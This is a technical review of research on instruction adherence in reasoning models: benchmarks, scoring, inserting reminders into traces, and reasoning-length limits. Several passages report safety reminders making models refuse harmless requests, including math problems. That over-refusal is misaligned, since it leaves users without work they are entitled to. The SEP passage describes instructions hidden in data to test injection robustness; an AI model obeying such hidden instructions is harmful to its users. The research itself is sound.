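# Training and inference fixes for instruction adherence in reasoning models

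## What adherence means for a reasoning model and how it is measured

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out extended intermediate working, called a reasoning trace, before it answers. One marker opens the trace and another closes it. The text after the closing marker is the final answer, and a user's formatting instructions usually apply only to this part. Instructions about the trace itself raise separate problems. Instruction adherence is the degree to which the output satisfies the constraints in the prompt, where a constraint is a single checkable requirement such as a word limit, a required language or a banned punctuation mark. In 2025 several research groups found that reasoning models, despite their strength in mathematics, often broke simple constraints. Researchers have since tried various fixes, some that act while the model runs and others that change its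 training.

Suppose a user asks how many tickets a theatre sells if it sells 50 a night for 25 nights, and adds, "In your entire response, refrain from the use of any commas." The model multiplies correctly in its trace and answers, "The theatre sells 1,250 tickets." The number is correct, but the comma in it breaks the instruction. A human reader would hardly mind, but a script that pastes the answer into a comma-separated file would split the number across two columns. This is roughly why developers care about constraints that look arbitrary.

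### How developers train reasoning models

Developers train reasoning models with two main methods, often one after the other. One is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the developer collects long worked solutions, usually from a stronger reasoning model, and trains the new model to reproduce them token by token (a token is a word or part of one). For *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025) built such a set by having the open model QwQ-32B solve about 40,000 mathematics problems. They removed wrong solutions and traces longer than 8,192 tokens, which left 18,000 examples. A model trained on such a set picks up the habits in its examples, and mathematics solutions seldom have to meet a word limit or avoid commas.

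Reinforcement learning (RL) with verifiable rewards needs no examples to copy. The model writes its own attempts, a program compares each result with the known answer, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. A common version is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of attempts at the same prompt and scores each against the rest of its group. If attempt *i* earns reward *r*ᵢ, its advantage is

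$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If the model makes 16 attempts and gets four right, with a reward of 1 for a right result and 0 for a wrong one, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right attempt then has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the right attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to these advantages. When all 16 attempts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. Because the reward depends only on the result, "1,250" and "1250" earn the same reward, and training does not discourage the comma.

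### The benchmarks

IFEval, from 2023, is the most widely used test of adherence. It has 541 prompts, each with one to three constraints drawn from 25 types that a short Python function can verify. ComplexBench, from 2024, has 1,150 human-written instructions with about four constraints each. Its scoring mixes fixed rules with yes/no questions that GPT-4 answers, according to *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026). *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) found that most models had overfitted to IFEval's 25 types, so it introduced IFBench, which has 300 prompts and 58 new constraint types, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. Models with as few as two billion parameters were already scoring above 80% on IFEval, while GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50% on IFBench.

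Fu and colleagues used IFEval to compare three reasoning models with the instruction-tuned models they were trained from. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct satisfied every constraint on 90.38% of prompts, while DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, the reasoning model trained from it, did so on 78.74%. The scores fell further for s1-32B, from 80.96% to 58.04%, and for OlympicCoder-32B, from 80.03% to 57.11%. These large drops might show only that the models had moved away from general writing, because IFEval consists of general requests and the extra training had concentrated on mathematics and code.

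To remove that doubt Fu and colleagues built MathIF, which attaches constraints to mathematics problems, the home ground of reasoning models. It uses 15 constraint types in four categories:

- one length constraint (at least, around or at most a given number of words);
- four lexical constraints, on keywords and on the language of the answer;
- seven format constraints, on matters such as bullet points, capital letters and commas;
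- three affix constraints, which fix how the response begins or ends.

A Python program can check each type of constraint. Fu and colleagues also combined the types into 30 pairs and 15 triples, after manually removing contradictory combinations. The problems come from five sources: 90 each from GSM8K (primary-school word problems), MATH-500 (high-school competition problems), Minerva and Olympiad, and all 60 from the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). That makes 420 prompts, 140 each with one, two and three constraints.

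### Scoring an answer

MathIF has two measures of adherence. For a prompt with *n* constraints, let *I*(*C*ᵢ) be 1 if the response meets constraint *i* and 0 if it does not. Then

$$\text{HAcc} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} I(C_i), \qquad \text{SAcc} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} I(C_i)$$

Hard accuracy (HAcc) gives full credit or none, while soft accuracy (SAcc) allows partial credit. For both, the benchmark score is the average over prompts.

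The theatre problem now has three constraints: use at most 30 words, use no commas, and finish with the exact phrase "Any other questions?" The model answers, "Fifty tickets a night for 25 nights makes 1,250 tickets. Any other questions?" The response meets the length and ending constraints, but "1,250" contains a comma. Hard accuracy is therefore 1 × 0 × 1 = 0, and soft accuracy is (1 + 0 + 1) / 3, or about 67%. Correctness, which MathIF scores separately, ignoring the constraints, is 1. The answer counts as 0 toward joint accuracy, which is the share of prompts on which the result is right *and* every constraint holds.

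Reporting correctness alongside adherence matters because a model can satisfy many constraints by doing less. For example, a one-word reply satisfies a ban on commas. Goldstein and colleagues criticize IFEval and IFBench because the benchmarks' scores do not reflect whether the response performed the task.

Hard accuracy also falls quickly as constraints are added, even when the model is no worse at following each one. In *ComplexIF*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on multi-turn conversations with one to three program-checked constraints. On average, the models satisfied every constraint in 33.4% of one-constraint tasks, 20.5% of two-constraint tasks and 12.5% of three-constraint tasks, while the share of individual constraints satisfied stayed between 33.4% and 40.1%. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026), which tested 15 models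 with up to 12 simultaneous constraints, even the strongest model dropped below 50% success at seven. A hard accuracy score therefore means little unless the reader knows how many constraints the prompts contained. The type of constraint also matters. On MathIF, the open model Qwen3-14B satisfied every constraint on 40.71% of two-constraint prompts but 47.86% of three-constraint prompts, presumably because the sampled triples contained easier constraints.

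Overall adherence scores can also hide regressions on particular constraints when a model's thinking mode is on, according to *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026). A user who needs one specific format should look at the score for that format.

When a program cannot check a requirement, such as a friendly tone, researchers use another language model as judge, which makes the absolute scores less reliable. Xu and colleagues had three judge models mark identical responses and found that a model's score moved by 7.1 points on average with the choice of judge, although the ranking of models hardly changed. Another problem arises when the judge is also one of the models being tested. In *The Instruction Gap*, Tripathi, Allu and Ahmed (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4 to count violations by 13 models on 600 business queries, including Claude Sonnet 4 itself, which came third behind two versions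 of GPT-5. MathIF's program checks avoid both problems, but they cover only requirements that code can express.

### What MathIF showed in May 2025

Fu and colleagues tested 23 open models. The best, Qwen3-14B, reached a hard accuracy of 50.71%, so it broke at least one constraint on about half the prompts. Model size predicted accuracy poorly, with Qwen3-4B scoring 44.05% and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B scoring 41.43%. With 420 prompts, the sampling error for a score near 50% is nearly five points either way, so a gap of two or three points is weak evidence that one model is better than another.

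Four models show how differently adherence and correctness can behave. All figures are percentages except the last column, which is in percentage points.

| Model | Hard accuracy | Soft accuracy | Correctness, no constraints | Correctness, with constraints | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 50.71 | 67.06 | 71.43 | 64.29 | −7.14 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 41.43 | 61.07 | 71.19 | 54.05 | −17.14 |
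| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 17.14 | 36.62 | 52.86 | 31.67 | −21.19 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | 15.47 | 35.52 | 65.48 | 67.62 | +2.14 |

Fu and colleagues report the change in relative terms, so the smallest model's loss of 21.19 points appears in their results as a 40.09% drop. The two DeepSeek models learned to reason by SFT alone, and models trained this way tended to lose the most correctness. There were exceptions, such as s1-32B, which was also trained only by SFT but lost under two points.

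Adherence fell on harder problems. Qwen3-14B satisfied every constraint on 71.11% of the GSM8K prompts and on 20.00% of the AIME prompts. Harder problems produce longer reasoning traces, and Fu and colleagues suspect that the model pays less attention to the constraint as the trace grows. Their cap of 16,384 tokens per output may also contribute, because a model still reasoning when it reaches the cap has written no final answer.

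The last column shows how much an unmodified model's correctness changes when constraints are added to the same problems. Qwen3-32B fell from 72.62% to 70.00%, a loss of 2.62 points. This is easily confused with the effect of a fix, which is measured by keeping the constraints in the prompt and comparing the model with and without the fix. If a fix lowered Qwen3-32B from 70.00% to 65.00%, it would be responsible for a loss of 5 points, not 7.62, because the constraints had already caused the other 2.62. A fix that retrains the model can also hurt performance on problems without constraints, which has to be measured separately.

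Models answer less accurately under constraints, but Fu and colleagues' table does not fully support their interpretation that obeying instructions compromises reasoning. If obedience caused the loss, the most obedient models should lose the most accuracy. Yet DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B satisfied every constraint on only 17.14% of prompts and lost 21 points, while Qwen3-32B did so on 43.81% and lost fewer than three. In the four models they broke down by problem source, the relative drop was also larger on easy GSM8K than on AIME. Some of the loss may come from the way constraints alter the written answer, which must match the reference exactly to count as correct.

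Their other argument for a trade-off comes from sorting the outputs of four models by whether the result was right and whether the constraints held. Few outputs met both criteria and more met only one, so they infer that models sacrifice one goal for the other. But few outputs would meet both if the two abilities were unrelated and both weak. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B was right on 36.43% of constrained prompts and satisfied every constraint on 22.14%. If the two were independent, it would do both on about 8% of prompts, satisfy the constraints with a wrong result on 14%, and be right while breaking a constraint on 28%. The joint share would therefore be the smallest of the three even without a trade-off, and a trade-off would have to push it below 8%.

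The evidence that reasoning training itself damages adherence is stronger, though uneven. Fu and colleagues trained four small Qwen2.5 models on mathematics and measured them before and after. SFT followed by RL raised Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks from 13.59% to 32.82%, but cut its hard accuracy on MathIF from 15.95% to 7.62%. RL without SFT lowered hard accuracy less, to 10.48%, and raised mathematics accuracy to 28.39%. The other three models started at about 10% hard accuracy and never fell by more than 2.2 points, or nine prompts out of 420. Only one model shows a clear loss, so the case rests more on the before-and-after IFEval scores. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026), the version of the study published in the proceedings of the July 2026 ACL conference, reaches the same conclusions; the figures above come from the May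 2025 version.

### Where frontier models stand in 2026

Those figures are now out of date. In May, Ai2 (2026), the institute that created IFBench, listed scores of 82.9% for Grok 4.20, 77.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 75.9% for GPT-5.5, with the leading Claude models between 54% and 59%. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent tester, dropped IFBench from its main index because the test no longer separated frontier models well enough. Harder tests still separate them. In October, Goldstein and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 scored 0.96 out of 1 when each constraint applied to one section of a document, but 0.71 when the constraints applied to the whole document. Claude Fable 5 scored 0.88 and 0.65. Those scores give partial credit, whereas ComplexIF, published in November, passes a response only if it meets every constraint. The best of 14 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 48.4% of ComplexIF's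 program-checked tasks, although a strong model had solved nearly every task at least once in eight tries. On the same tasks, the three open models that Xu and colleagues ran at different reasoning settings adhered better with more reasoning.

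## Restating the instruction inside the reasoning

If a model loses track of an instruction while it reasons, one remedy is to repeat the instruction in the reasoning trace. Anyone who runs an open model can do this by inserting text as the model writes the trace, without changing the model's weights. Two groups tried this in 2025. One repeated the constraint at the end of the trace, just before the final answer. The other put a reminder at the start, worded in the first person like the rest of the trace.

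### Why a constraint might fade

Before a language model writes each token, every attention head (a component that draws information from earlier text) spreads a total weight of one over all the tokens so far. Tokens with more weight contribute more to what the model writes next. A long trace puts thousands of tokens between the constraint and the answer, and the constraint has to share the fixed total with them. This could explain the loss of attention that Fu and colleagues suspect.

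If an attention head spread its weight evenly over all tokens, a 12-token constraint in a 100-token prompt would receive 12% of it when the model answers at once, about 1.1% after a reasoning trace of 1,000 tokens, and 0.12% after 10,000. Real heads are more selective, so Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, measured how much a prompt still affects a model's internal state as more text follows it. Xiang gave small open models pairs of different prompts, followed both with the same human-written text, and tracked the difference between the two internal states. Beyond the first layers, the difference shrank roughly as $t^{-\alpha}$, where $t$ is the number of tokens since the prompt and $\alpha$ is about 0.55 to 0.7. With $\alpha$ at 0.6, the difference after 1,000 tokens is about a quarter of what it was after 100.

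Xiang's set-up uses fixed text after the prompt, but a reasoning model writes its own trace and may copy the constraint into it ("no commas, so I'll write 1250"). This keeps the constraint close to the answer even when the prompt is far away. Restating the constraint by hand ensures that the trace contains it.

### Measuring attention to the constraint

Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Fails*, looked for direct evidence that reasoning draws attention away from constraints. They compared models answering IFEval prompts directly with the same models told to think step by step first. Adherence fell in 13 of 14 models. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, for example, went from satisfying 75.2% of constraints to 59.0%. To find out why, they defined a metric called constraint attention, which they compute as follows:

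1. GPT-4o picks out the words in the prompt that state each constraint. The tokens in those words form a set *C*.
2. The model responds to the prompt twice, once directly and once with reasoning before the answer.
3. For each token *t* that the model writes and each layer *l*, they average the attention weights over all heads. This gives a weight $a_j^{(l,t)}$ for every earlier token *j*.
4. They average those weights over the constraint tokens, and then over the set *A* of tokens in the answer.
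5. They subtract the result with reasoning from the result without it.

In symbols,

$$\alpha^{(l,t)} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{j \in C} a_j^{(l,t)}, \qquad \bar{\beta}^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{t \in A} \alpha^{(l,t)}, \qquad \Delta\beta = \bar{\beta}_{\text{direct}} - \bar{\beta}_{\text{reasoning}}$$

A positive $\Delta\beta$ means that the answer attends less to the constraint after reasoning. The researchers plot this drop by layer. To graph attention over a whole response, they average $\alpha^{(l,t)}$ across the layers.

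The drop was positive in most cases. On average, it was larger when reasoning had worsened adherence than when reasoning had improved it, mainly in the early and middle layers. The plots cover two small models, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Neither is a reasoning model in the sense used here, since both reasoned only because they were prompted to.

The first of these findings is almost inevitable. Suppose again that attention weight spreads evenly over the preceding tokens. If 200 tokens precede the next one in a direct answer, each constraint token gets 0.5% of the weight. Adding a 400-token trace lowers that to 0.17%, whether or not the trace does any harm. The contrast between the better and worse cases is more informative, and it supports the claim that low attention to the constraint predicts failure. It does not show that low attention causes failure, because a third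 factor, such as an instruction that is hard to carry out, could produce both.

The metric can also mislead when used to judge a fix, because the set *C* contains only tokens in the prompt. If the model restates the constraint in its trace and then attends to that copy, constraint attention will be low even though adherence may be perfect. Attention weights are an unreliable guide to influence anyway. Xiang notes that some tokens, often the first in the context, receive a lot of weight but carry little information about the prompt.

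Some of the failures may come from the reasoning alone. In one example from Li and colleagues, the model wrote an Italian haiku without commas but still failed the ban on commas because its reasoning contained some, so attention during the answer did not cause the failure.

Their data on trace length also fit poorly with dilution. If distance from the prompt were the main problem, longer traces should do more damage, so the correlation between reasoning length and change in score should be negative. Across 13 models and two benchmarks, it stayed between −0.18 and +0.15. The two most negative values on IFEval come from models distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, but even these correlations are weak.

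Changing attention directly gives better evidence of cause. Xiang increased models' attention to an instruction, and adherence rose, though the models became slightly worse at predicting ordinary text. They also began to echo the instruction in their output. In multi-turn conversations, where the improvement was only a trend, a constant boost did as well as one that grew with the length of the text. Extra attention to an instruction therefore seems to help, but this does not establish that growing distance from the instruction was the problem.

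### Repeating the constraint before the answer

Fu and colleagues tested the distance explanation by repeating the prompt's constraint immediately before the answer. When the reasoning ends, they append the word "Wait", which prolongs the trace, followed by the original constraint. In the theatre example, the model works out that 50 × 25 is 1,250 and is about to answer. The inserted text makes it continue from "Wait" and the ban on commas, and it may then write "1250".

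The experiment, run in May 2025, used three open models, with the constraints in the prompt both before and after. All figures except those in the last column are percentages.

| Model | Adherence before | Adherence after | Correctness before | Correctness after | Correctness points lost per adherence point gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 43.81 | 59.29 | 70.00 | 63.81 | 0.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 17.14 | 21.66 | 31.67 | 22.38 | 2.1 |
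| Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B (soft accuracy) | 32.26 | 33.14 | 51.90 | 30.00 | 25 |

Adherence is measured as hard accuracy for the first two models and soft accuracy for the third, so the last ratio is not strictly comparable with the others. The difference hardly matters, because Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B gained less than one point of adherence and lost 21.90 points of correctness.

The study describes this as a "modest cost" to problem-solving accuracy. That is fair for Qwen3-32B, which met every constraint on 65 more prompts out of 420 and solved 26 fewer problems, a drop of about 9%. The losses in the other two models were too large to call modest. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B met every constraint on 19 more prompts but solved 39 fewer problems, a drop of 29%, and Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B solved 92 fewer, a drop of 42%.

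The ratios are rough. If one treats the two runs of each model as independent samples, the 95% interval for Qwen3-32B's loss of correctness extends from about zero to 12.5 points, and the interval for the small DeepSeek model's gain in adherence includes zero. The true intervals are probably somewhat narrower, because both runs used the same prompts. Qwen3-32B's gain in adherence and the other two models' losses of correctness are too large to attribute to chance.

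Joint accuracy matters most to a user who needs a correct answer in the right format, but Fu and colleagues do not report it for this experiment. Their figures allow a rough estimate if correctness and adherence are independent. On that assumption, Qwen3-32B's joint accuracy would rise from about 31% to 38%, while that of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B would fall from 5.4% to 4.8%. Repeating the instruction would then be worthwhile only for the larger model.

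It is not clear why correctness falls. "Wait" extends reasoning that the model was ready to end, so the model may abandon a correct result or reach the study's token cap before it answers. The inserted constraint could also do harm by shifting the last part of the reasoning from the problem to the formatting. Fu and colleagues tested "Wait" without the constraint on the small DeepSeek model, and soft accuracy, which measures adherence, fell on the GSM8K problems as they inserted "Wait" more often. The gain in adherence therefore probably comes from the restated constraint. But that experiment measured only adherence, so it doesn't show how much each insertion contributes to the loss of correctness.

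The way the text is delivered may matter as much as its content. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (October 2026) studied how to make models correct their own reasoning and compared two ways of giving the same model the same short text. In one, the text continued the model's own output. In the other, the researchers ended the model's turn, presented the text as a new user message, and let the model start again. The model tended to stay on its original path after the inline text, while the user message redirected it. The model may treat a short insertion after a long run of its own text as more of the same. The study concerned mistaken reasoning, not formatting constraints, but its method would be easy to try on MathIF, where the restated constraint is also a short insertion at the end of a long trace.

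### A first-person reminder at the start

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention*, propose a more general scheme. They define an intervention function that runs before each new token of the trace. It takes the prompt *x* and the trace so far, $r_{<i}$, and either lets the model carry on or returns a revised trace for the model to continue from. In principle the function could rewrite anything. In the simple version that they mostly use, it watches for trigger strings:

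$$\text{intervene}(x, r_{<i}) = \begin{cases} [r_{<i}, v] & \text{if } r_{<i} \text{ ends with a string in } S \\ \text{no intervention} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

*S* is the set of trigger strings, *v* is the text to insert, and the square brackets mean that *v* follows the existing trace. If *S* contains the marker that opens the trace, *v* goes at the start, and if it contains the closing marker, *v* goes at the end, roughly where Fu and colleagues put their text. Trigger words such as "wait" and "Hmm" allow insertions where the model is reconsidering.

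For IFEval, Wu and colleagues inserted the text at the start of the reasoning. GPT-4o first wrote a reminder of each prompt's constraints, such as "Ensure the answer does not use any commas." A script changed this to "I should ensure the answer does not use any commas," and the reasoning model continued from there. Because GPT-4o had already identified the constraints, some of any improvement might come from that step rather than from the reminder's position. Wu and colleagues therefore also tested the same reminder at the end of the user's prompt, and both reminders together. The table gives each model's hard accuracy in percent.

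| Model | No reminder | Reminder in trace | Reminder in prompt | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 55.08 | 60.99 | 60.99 | 62.85 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 70.43 | 75.42 | 72.83 | 74.31 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 70.43 | 77.08 | 75.23 | 77.63 |
| QwQ-32B | 79.30 | 82.26 | 81.33 | 82.44 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 56.56 | 65.43 | 62.85 | 66.17 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 79.85 | 80.41 | 82.07 | 82.44 |

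The reminder in the trace raised adherence by 2.96–6.65 points in the four models in the study's main text. Including the two Llama models from the appendix widens the range to 0.56–8.87 points.

Little of this gain depends on putting the reminder in the trace. Averaged over the six models, the reminder added 5.0 points in the trace and 3.9 in the prompt, a difference of about one point, or five or six prompts out of 541. Position made no difference for the smallest Qwen model, and the reminder helped the largest Llama more when it was in the prompt. There is fairly good evidence that restating constraints helps, but little evidence that it helps more inside the reasoning.

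Even the size of the overall gain depends on which baseline is used. In *ThinkPilot*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) reran two of the same models without any reminder and got higher baseline scores than Wu and colleagues had (75.4% for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and 82.0% for QwQ-32B). Compared with these baselines, the scores Wu and colleagues published for the reminder in the trace are gains of only 1.7 and 0.3 points. This comparison is also imperfect because it combines one group's baseline with another group's result. But a five-point difference in baseline between laboratories is a reason for caution about an effect of the same size.

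*ThinkPilot* also shows that search can find a better opening. It starts with a handful of candidate openings for the trace, scores them on the task, and keeps the best. A language model then combines and alters these to produce new candidates, and the process repeats. Unlike the GPT-4o reminders, the resulting text does not depend on the user's constraints. It raised R1-Distill-Qwen-32B to 81.8% on IFEval, a gain of 6.4 points over the new baseline, but added only 1.6 points for QwQ-32B and 0.4 for Qwen3-8B. On a second instruction-following test, QwQ-32B scored 35.6% with no inserted text, 47.5% with the best opening, and only 30.6% when the search favoured kinds of reasoning that had not suited the task.

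Position made more difference on a related problem, deciding which of two instructions to obey. The SEP benchmark gives a model a task and some data, and hides an unrelated instruction in the data. For example, a model might have to summarise meeting notes that also contain a request to say what books are made of. Robustness is the share of cases where the model ignores the hidden instruction. Wu and colleagues started the trace with a sentence about following only the instructions in the task, and tested this on 500 examples. Robustness in R1-Distill-Qwen-32B rose from 34.8% to 50.2%, compared with 46.2% for a reminder in the prompt and 66.4% for both together. QwQ-32B rose from 22.2% to 31.4%, but the prompt reminder alone did better, at 36.2%, and the two together reached 43.4%. The gains for the 7B and 14B Qwen models were smaller, at 3.2 and 4.4 points.

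### What the reminder costs in accuracy

On SEP, the first-person reminder seems to have little effect on how well the model does the main task. Utility, which measures this when the data contain no hidden instruction, changed by at most 0.73 points in the four main models, and the largest loss in the appendix was 1.47 points, for R1-Distill-Llama-8B. However, utility is GPT-4o-mini's rating out of ten for qualities such as helpfulness, relevance and depth, rescaled to 100, rather than a count of correct answers, and a judge of this kind could easily miss an arithmetic error.

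IFEval cannot provide a useful measure of correctness, because most of its prompts ask for writing that has no correct answer. Wu and colleagues did not measure mathematics accuracy with the IFEval reminders in place, so they report adherence gains without the correctness scores that MathIF includes.

The closest test in their own study is in an appendix on overlong reasoning, where they inserted "I need to solve it without thinking too much" at the start of the trace and ran 500 problems from the MATH benchmark. Accuracy fell from 89.4% to 88.6% in R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and from 90.8% to 90.0% in the 32B model, but rose from 90.0% to 90.6% in QwQ-32B. Each change amounts to three or four problems. So an extra sentence at the start of the trace does not by itself derail mathematical reasoning. But this sentence was about brevity, and the problems had no formatting constraints.

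Later measurements are much less reassuring, showing that Thinking Intervention can reduce accuracy on math problems. Li, Lin and colleagues used it as a comparison method for safety, inserting text that reminds the model to behave responsibly. Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 93.0% to 46.4% on the 500 MATH problems and from 70.0% to 30.0% on the 2024 AIME. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's accuracy fell by 9.6 points on MATH and 13.7 on AIME, while the 32B model's fell by only 2.6 and 3.9.

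One possible reason is that the safety reminder made models refuse harmless requests, including math problems. Qwen3-8B's compliance with safe prompts fell from 98.0% to 62.5%. But the 7B model's compliance fell much further, from 100% to 34.5%, while its math accuracy fell far less, so refusal cannot be the whole explanation. A reminder about commas shouldn't cause refusals and may well be safer. Still, adding a sentence at the start of the trace has reduced the number of correct answers by anywhere from nothing to half, depending on the sentence and the model, so its effect is worth measuring on the task at hand.

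### Start or end

Wu and colleagues tried inserting text at the start, middle and end of the trace, and found the start most effective. But they ran this comparison on safety benchmarks, where success means refusing a harmful request. With a reminder in the prompt as well, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B refused about 70% of unsafe requests when the text was inserted at the start and about 50% when it was inserted later. Wu and colleagues suggest that reasoning becomes harder to redirect the longer it has run. This is plausible for refusals, because a model that has used a thousand tokens to plan a harmful answer has already decided to comply. But a late reminder could work just as well or better for a ban on commas, which has no bearing on how to multiply 50 by 25 and matters only once the model starts to write its answer.

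Their attention analysis does little to settle the question. It covers one harmful request to R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and only the final layer's attention weights. With "You are a safe assistant" in the prompt, the sentence received little attention from later reasoning, and the model complied. With "I am a safe assistant" at the start of the trace, the sentence received far more attention, and the model refused. But the first trace was long and the second was only a few sentences, so attention was spread over much less text in the second case. Part of the difference in attention may therefore be a result of the refusal rather than its cause.

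Two studies from early 2026 give some reason to expect that late insertions affect the result and the format differently. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) estimated how much each reasoning step affects a model's final result and found that the influence was concentrated in the early and middle steps. On GSM8K, steps after about 85% of the way through had little effect or made the result worse. If this holds for long traces, text appended at the end is unlikely to improve the result and may make it worse, which fits the losses in the MathIF experiment.

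Compliance with format constraints seems to depend more on what comes just before the answer. *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026) tested o4-mini, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama-3.3-70B on prompts that combined a formatting constraint with other work. Compliance fell most for constraints that apply at the end of the response, such as a required closing phrase, where it dropped by 50% in DeepSeek-V3.1. Making the constraint more prominent in the prompt recovered some of the loss, and the gains were largest (13 to 21%) on prompts that included long news articles. Repetition just before the answer should be most useful for constraints of this kind.

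Restating the instruction may also help more with bans than with requirements. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) found that AI agents in long conversations gradually stopped obeying bans but kept obeying requirements. The study attributes this mainly to dilution, but its data also fit another explanation. A model that ends every message with a required phrase adds a new example of the rule to the conversation each time, while avoiding bullet points adds no reminder of the ban. Under either explanation, bans need restating more than requirements do. Breaking down the MathIF results by type of constraint would show whether repetition helped more with, for example, the ban on commas than with the required keywords.

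No experiment has yet compared the same reminder at the start of the trace, at the end, and in the prompt, on problems that have both constraints and correct answers. The largest gain in adherence so far, Qwen3-32B's 15 points, comes from the end of the trace on MathIF, while the gains from the start come from IFEval, so it is unclear how much of the difference is due to position. Wu and colleagues point out that most providers of closed models do not let customers insert text into the reasoning, and that offering this could help attackers get around safety training. Those customers can still put the reminder in the prompt, which produced about four fifths of the average gain on IFEval.

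## Limiting how long the model reasons

If a model loses track of a constraint over a long trace, a developer can shorten the trace instead of repeating the constraint, and adherence should rise. Capping the length of training outputs did not clearly improve adherence on MathIF. The L1 models, which are trained to reason for a requested number of tokens, did better, though perhaps not because their traces are short.

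### Ways to set a limit

The simplest way to limit reasoning is to ask for a certain length in the prompt, but models without special training follow such requests poorly. In tests for *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), Qwen3-8B used 433 tokens on GSM8K problems when the prompt asked for 256, and 735 when it asked for 1,024. The length seems to depend more on the problem than on the request.

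A developer who controls the model's decoding can enforce the limit with budget forcing, which *s1* (2025) introduced. As *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes it, the method can either shorten or prolong the reasoning. When the trace reaches the limit, the software appends the closing marker, sometimes followed by "Final Answer:", and the model answers based on its reasoning so far. The software can also prolong the reasoning by suppressing the closing marker and, usually, adding "Wait". In the *s1* experiments, traces averaged between 7,108 and 8,263 tokens when the prompt only stated a budget, and between 1,024 and 6,330 when the software also enforced it.

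Reinforcement learning can instead train the model to write short traces. The developer caps the length of each training attempt, and an attempt that reaches the cap without an answer gets a reward of 0, even if its reasoning was promising. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem. Two give the right answer, one gives a wrong answer, and five run out of tokens. The two right attempts get a reward of 1 and the other six get 0, so GRPO makes the two more likely and the six less likely. Over many problems, this favours reasoning that fits under the cap.

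Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, reward a requested length directly. They add "Think for *N* tokens" to each training problem, with *N* drawn at random between 100 and 4,000, and score an output of *n* tokens as

$$r_{\text{exact}} = \mathbb{I}(\text{correct}) - \alpha\,|N - n|$$

where $\mathbb{I}(\text{correct})$ is 1 for a right result and 0 for a wrong one, and $\alpha$ is 0.0003. With a target of 1,000 tokens, a right result earns 1.00 at exactly 1,000 tokens and 0.85 at 1,500, while a wrong result of exactly the right length earns 0. The resulting model is L1-Exact. Further training with a second reward turns it into L1-Max, which treats the target as an upper limit:

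$$r_{\text{max}} = \mathbb{I}(\text{correct}) \cdot \text{clip}\big(\alpha (N - n) + 0.5,\ 0,\ 1\big)$$

The clip function keeps the value between 0 and 1. If $\alpha$ is again 0.0003, a correct answer gets a reward of 0.50 at the target length, 0.65 if the output is 500 tokens shorter, and 0.35 if it is 500 tokens longer. Wrong answers get zero, so stopping early increases the reward only if the answer is still correct.

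The average output length came within about 3% of the target on mathematics but was 20–40% off on other subjects. Because these figures are based on averages, outputs that are too long cancel out those that are too short, and a single output may miss the target by much more. The method has spread beyond small research models. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes training that model with both rewards, using budgets from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens.

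### Capping the training attempts

Fu and colleagues tested how a token cap affects adherence. They continued RL training of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on about 40,000 mathematics problems, with caps of 1k, 2k, 4k and 8k tokens, and measured each model's adherence on MathIF. They also averaged each model's accuracy on five mathematics tests without added constraints. All figures are percentages.

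| Model | Hard accuracy | Soft accuracy | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.14 | 36.62 | 36.13 |
| 1k cap | 19.05 | 39.88 | 28.73 |
| 2k cap | 16.43 | 36.75 | 36.32 |
| 4k cap | 16.91 | 35.87 | 40.03 |
| 8k cap | 14.29 | 34.13 | 39.82 |

Fu and colleagues conclude that adherence consistently declines as the cap rises. Hard accuracy is in fact slightly higher at 4k than at 2k, and the differences are small for a benchmark of 420 prompts. The standard error of the original model's score is

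$$\sqrt{\frac{0.1714 \times 0.8286}{420}} \approx 0.018$$

or 1.8 points. A difference between two models carries the error of both, about 2.6 points, so it has to exceed roughly five points to be significant at the usual 95% level. No difference in hard accuracy does. Compared with the original model, the 1k model satisfied every constraint on eight more prompts, and the 2k, 4k and 8k models on three, one and twelve fewer. Even the gap between the 1k and 8k models, 4.76 points, falls just short, and a test for a trend across the four caps gives a p-value of about 0.09.

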